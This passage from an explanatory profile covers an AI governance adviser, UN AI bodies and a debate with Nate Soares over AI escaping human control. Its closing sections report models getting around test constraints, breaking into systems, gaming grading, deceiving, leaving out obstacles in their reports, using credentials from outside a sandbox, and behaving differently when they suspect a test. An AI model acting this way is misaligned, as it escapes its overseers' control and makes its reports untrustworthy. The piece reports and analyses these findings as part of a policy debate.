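The panel's first thematic brief, on September 21, fits Dhar's essay less well. Dhar had listed "a machine that outgrows its makers" among the scary stories that hold some truth but obscure what AI is already doing to people's lives. The brief is about AI agents and the risk of losing human control, and uses an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. The brief also eases a worry Manyika raised at the Summit of the Future, that a panel reporting as slowly as the IPCC would be useless for AI.

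The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. All 193 UN members were invited and 163 came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. That is far more than took part in the earlier initiatives. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* instead describes it as the first AI forum in which all 193 members sat at the same table.

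The meeting produced a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw views converging on four points:

- AI's promise for development
- the need to close gaps in computing power, data and skills
- respect for human rights, especially the protection of children
- the impossibility of any one government or company governing AI alone

Few governments would have disputed any of these before the meeting. The next meeting, in New York in May 2027, will be a harder test because its chairs must negotiate "common understandings" among governments on the priorities for international AI governance.

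### Washington's objection

The United States called for a recorded vote on the panel's members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2 in favor, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 UN members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the United States also refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies.

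The objection is wrong about what the two bodies do, since the panel's reports may not prescribe policy and the Dialogue can only discuss it. It is stronger as a warning about what might follow. The Advisory Body wrote that worsening risks might one day justify international monitoring, verification and enforcement. Such rules would fall mainly on American companies, while most of the governments voting for them would have no AI industry to lose. Some of those governments also use AI to watch their own citizens, a danger Dhar acknowledges.

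The usual answer is that AI's harms cross borders, so countries that do not build AI still have a stake in how others build it. That justifies giving them a voice, but it does not show that the UN could make the United States comply. An international regime without the country that has three-quarters of the computing power would not cover most frontier models.

### Who would enforce the guidelines?

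Supporters of the UN bodies have more trouble with the question of enforcement. Chow (2025) observed in *The UN's AI warnings grow louder* that Silicon Valley companies "are not bound by UN advisories". A WNYC listener told Dhar that autumn that companies break rules until someone catches them and then pay small penalties, and asked how anyone would enforce UN guidelines.

Dhar began with their usual case for public AI capacity, giving the example of a coastal town that needs a model no technology company sells, one that can help it decide between restoring mangroves and building walls against the rising sea. They said that besides limiting companies, regulation should set out a positive vision for public-purpose AI, pay for research, and protect people's ability to refuse consent and opt out.

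The answer includes no enforcement mechanism, such as an inspector, court, penalty or treaty. A bad company might lose some customers to a public alternative, but that would not stop it from breaking a rule. Earlier in the programme, Dhar had called for "international compacts" and red lines, including a ban on AI that controls lethal weapons by itself, also without saying who would police them. Resolution 79/325 puts the weapons question outside the remit of both new bodies.

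The Advisory Body had deliberately left enforcement out. Artigas said at the Summit of the Future that the members did not think the UN was the right place to regulate AI globally, and that a new agency would take too long to build. Ian Bremmer, a fellow member, added that governments would not have approved one. The UN says that it does not replace national regulators, which suggests a better answer than the one Dhar gave on the radio. Many countries cannot inspect the AI systems they import, and an independent panel could give their regulators evidence they could not gather themselves. The regulators would then enforce national law. But a small country would still need to pass such a law, and be an important enough market for companies to obey it.

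### Other advisory posts

Dhar's twelve-month term on the Advisory Body ended in autumn 2024. WNYC still introduced Dhar as a member a year later, and Carnegie Council's profile also describes the membership in the present tense.

Biographies list several other advisory roles but generally don't describe what Dhar did in them or give dates, so it is hard to tell which are current. None of the organisations can bind a government or a company.

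- **Global Partnership on AI:** an intergovernmental programme in which experts study the responsible use of AI. It joined forces with the OECD's AI programme in 2024.
- **OECD expert group on AI futures:** specialists who advise the OECD on AI's possible long-term benefits and risks. The group contributed to an OECD paper on the subject in 2024.
- **World Economic Forum groups:** panels of executives, officials and academics who write recommendations on technology policy.
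- **Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI:** a university institute that researches AI and its effects on society, and briefs policymakers.
- **MIT Solve:** a programme that runs competitions for social ventures and helps the winners find funding.

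## The dispute over whether AI could escape human control

Dhar's advisory work is based on the idea that people can steer AI if they build the right institutions. Nate Soares expects this not to hold for the most capable systems. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In autumn 2025, the WNYC host Brian Lehrer played Dhar a 45-second clip of Soares and asked for a response. The answer is probably Dhar's fullest public statement on whether AI could cause human extinction.

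The "it" in the book's title is superintelligence, AI much more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says the institute would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

### Soares's argument

In the clip, Soares called a future in which humans are "happy and healthy and free" a narrow target, one that people often miss even though many are trying to hit it. He said nobody knows how to point an AI in that direction, so it will probably go somewhere else. On his argument, a very capable AI would be dangerous if its goals left no room for people, even if it did not hate them.

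Soares blames the way companies make AI. They train a network on huge amounts of data, adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers don't write down its goals and can't reliably read them afterwards. In the WNYC interview *Warnings From an AI Doomsayer*, he said humans can make AI smarter than themselves, just as a person can build a chess program that beats its maker. He thinks it is dangerous to "grow" such systems without understanding them.

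When Lehrer put the argument to Dhar, he added that people can talk to each other and correct their course, but may be unable to do that with a superintelligent AI. Soares likewise argues in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025) that there are no retries with superintelligence. Engineers made aircraft safer partly by studying crashes, but nobody could use the lessons from a superintelligence's first serious failure if that failure left humans powerless.

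The claim that everyone will die because nobody can aim AI reliably is open to doubt. Developers already influence how their models behave, and their methods may improve before superintelligence arrives. The Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that any path to extinction would include checkpoints that alert people to the danger. Soares points to threshold effects in intelligence, where a modest gain in ability greatly changes what a system can do. If he is right, developers may learn little about the first dangerous system from the harmless one just before it.

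### Dhar's reply

Dhar called the possibility of AI escaping human control "a real and potential threat" that society should study, and said they could "absolutely see a world" in which bad decisions about governance let it happen.

Dhar then attributed the fear to ordinary Americans' existing feeling that they lack control over technology. Dhar could hardly find anyone who felt they'd had a say in what the internet and social media became, and said that talk of superintelligence wraps that feeling in "a little bit of science fiction".

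Dhar countered Soares's title with their own slogan, "if we govern it, we thrive". Dhar cited AI tools for health workers and wildfire forecasting as evidence that well-governed AI improves lives. Later in the programme, Dhar asked people to respond to the harms of existing, unregulated systems with the same emotional energy they bring to superintelligence.

Dhar also proposed red lines, saying that AI should never have autonomous control of lethal weapons and should not make decisions about human welfare without human contact and engagement, and potentially human control. A bioethics professor who phoned in wanted to distinguish software that supports a decision from software that replaces the person making it. Dhar agreed that this was the right question and said they wanted a human "in control of the final outcome".

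In other interviews Dhar gives the danger less weight. In Investec's *Reclaiming the future from the algorithm*, Dhar said they were not worried about "an AI system 100 years from now" deciding that humans are bad, but about whether society could cope, ten years from now, with millions of people who feel "kicked out of a social contract". The producers' summary in What Next?'s *Reclaiming the Future from the Algorithm* puts uncontrollable AI in "the realm of Sci-Fi", though that may not be Dhar's wording. Asked in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2025) what kept them up at night, Dhar answered that "too few will have the power to shape the technology itself".

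### How well the reply holds up

Even if people fear superintelligence because they had bad experiences with social media, they could still be right to fear it. Soares's argument is about how companies train AI, and Dhar did not say which step of it fails.

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has a related explanation for AI companies' own warnings. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says technology leaders market their systems as all-powerful instead of discussing how unreliable they are, and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. This supports Dhar's demand for attention to present harms, since a company could use warnings of a distant catastrophe to distract from a faulty product, though those warnings could still be true.

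The slogan about governing has a bigger gap, because Dhar's historical precedents are reassuring only if people can still correct a mistake with superintelligence, which Soares denies. In the op-ed *AI's development still depends on all of us*, Dhar recalls that the Industrial Revolution brought 80-hour weeks in dangerous factories until labour movements won weekends and safety laws. The internet and social media, Dhar says, also arrived before the rules. In each case people suffered harm first and corrected it later, if at all. Dhar also writes that AI "isn't an autonomous force with inevitable outcomes". That is true of the decision to build a superintelligence, but the dispute is over whether it would remain true of the finished system.

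The red lines have a similar limit. They restrict what people may hand over to AI, so they work only on systems that stay within the limits people set. Keeping AI away from weapons would still be sensible, since it would reduce the damage from a system that broke those limits. But a system that can break into other computers may not need anyone to give it access. AI companies have publicly reported models that got around test constraints and broke into other systems, according to Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026). David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, says there that people should expect this when control techniques are so primitive, and he calls for a halt.

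Dhar's 100-year horizon is also hard to defend. MIRI's estimate is much shorter, and Soares's argument does not depend on a machine deciding that humans are bad. In 2025, Dhar told Context that getting AI's framework wrong in the next five years would set humanity on a very different path for decades. If MIRI is even roughly right about timing, governments may have to deal with mass displacement and loss of control in the same period.

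Dhar's argument about priorities is stronger. Biased hiring software and unexplained insurance refusals are already hurting people, while extinction is a forecast. Much of the work also overlaps, since both problems would be easier to address with inspectors who can examine a model and the legal power to keep it off the market.

### Where Dhar and Soares agree

Dhar told Politico that developers give agentic systems autonomy but "don't really know yet how to control" what those systems will be able to do or become. That is close to Soares's premise. In Imminent's *Futures in Context*, Dhar said that over the last 25 years people had reached for "potentially godlike power" with AI while forgetting the warnings about hubris in the myths of Prometheus and Icarus.

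Soares also wants governance. In Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast, he argues that the United States, China and other countries should jointly stop superintelligence. A ban would need laws, inspectors and an agreement between rivals, so "if we govern it, we thrive" is compatible with banning superintelligence.

Soares and Dhar disagree mainly over what to govern. Soares wants to stop companies from building a particular kind of system, while Dhar mostly wants to change who owns AI, who benefits from it and how institutions use it. Dhar came closest to Soares's position in the June 2026 TIME essay, which called for public review of decisions about frontier models, but the essay does not say whether the reviewers could forbid a model.

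### A debate that came back

Dhar also told Politico they were surprised by how quickly the conversation had moved from existential risk, security and regulation to what people could usefully do with AI. They welcomed the change because people close to a problem were now finding their own solutions. The interview is undated, but the observation was fair for its time, probably 2025. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, introduces a March 2026 interview with Soares and likewise says that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

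Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces the dispute's revival in September 2026 to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI act as people intend) at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. Coxon's post reached 156 million views, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026).

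Within days, the heads of both companies called for a slower pace. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that large numbers of AI agents acting together could become capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not spend more time on safeguards, according to Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said development should be "slower than it otherwise could be", though he did not want it to stop.

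Views of a post measure attention better than belief, but a poll that month supports the same conclusion. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac survey in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The shift that Dhar described was real but did not last. Neither the lull nor the revival is much evidence of how large the risk is.

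Dhar does not appear to have published a response to the September warnings. In November 2026, Dhar joined the Brookings podcast episode *Who decides the future of AI?*, which covered Dhar's usual themes of creating an inclusive AI future and funding AI for all. Franzen takes a position close to Dhar's. He worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill each other.

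### Evidence from the laboratories

Some of the most pessimistic evidence from late 2026 comes from experts in the technology. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His three-year figure is a judgement, but researchers can look for the mechanism in existing models.

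On November 24, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many staff no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. The public can do little to check these accounts, but they come from people with better access than Soares or Dhar.

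OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra can support either side. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company dropped a planned October release after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had trained a model it did not trust, but it also noticed the problem and held the model back. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work.

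Anthropic's results are the best evidence that control can improve. In November the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

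That large drop is hard to reconcile with the view that developers cannot influence their models at all. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere, so the 3.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

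Soares's claim that nobody can reliably aim these systems holds up well for now. Tests on current models cannot establish his much broader prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone. Dhar's optimism depends on control methods that developers do not yet have, or on rules strong enough to make them wait until they do.

### What would settle it

Researchers do not yet know whether any method of control will keep working when a model recognises a test and is more capable than the people checking it. Outside auditors might demonstrate such a method convincingly by using it to reliably find faults that developers had secretly planted in these models. Governments could then require the method by law, and Dhar's claim that outcomes depend on governance would be much stronger.

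Without such methods, safety depends on whether a public body can halt an unsafe model. The US government showed some of that power in June 2026, when it effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced product. But taking a product off the market does not stop a company from using the model internally or training a stronger one. Axios reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic says that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

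A public body would therefore need authority over training as well as sales. PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) reported that President Trump rejected calls for greater oversight in September, and the UN's new bodies can only advise. The halt Soares wants would also have to bind developers in China, which the June intervention could not do.
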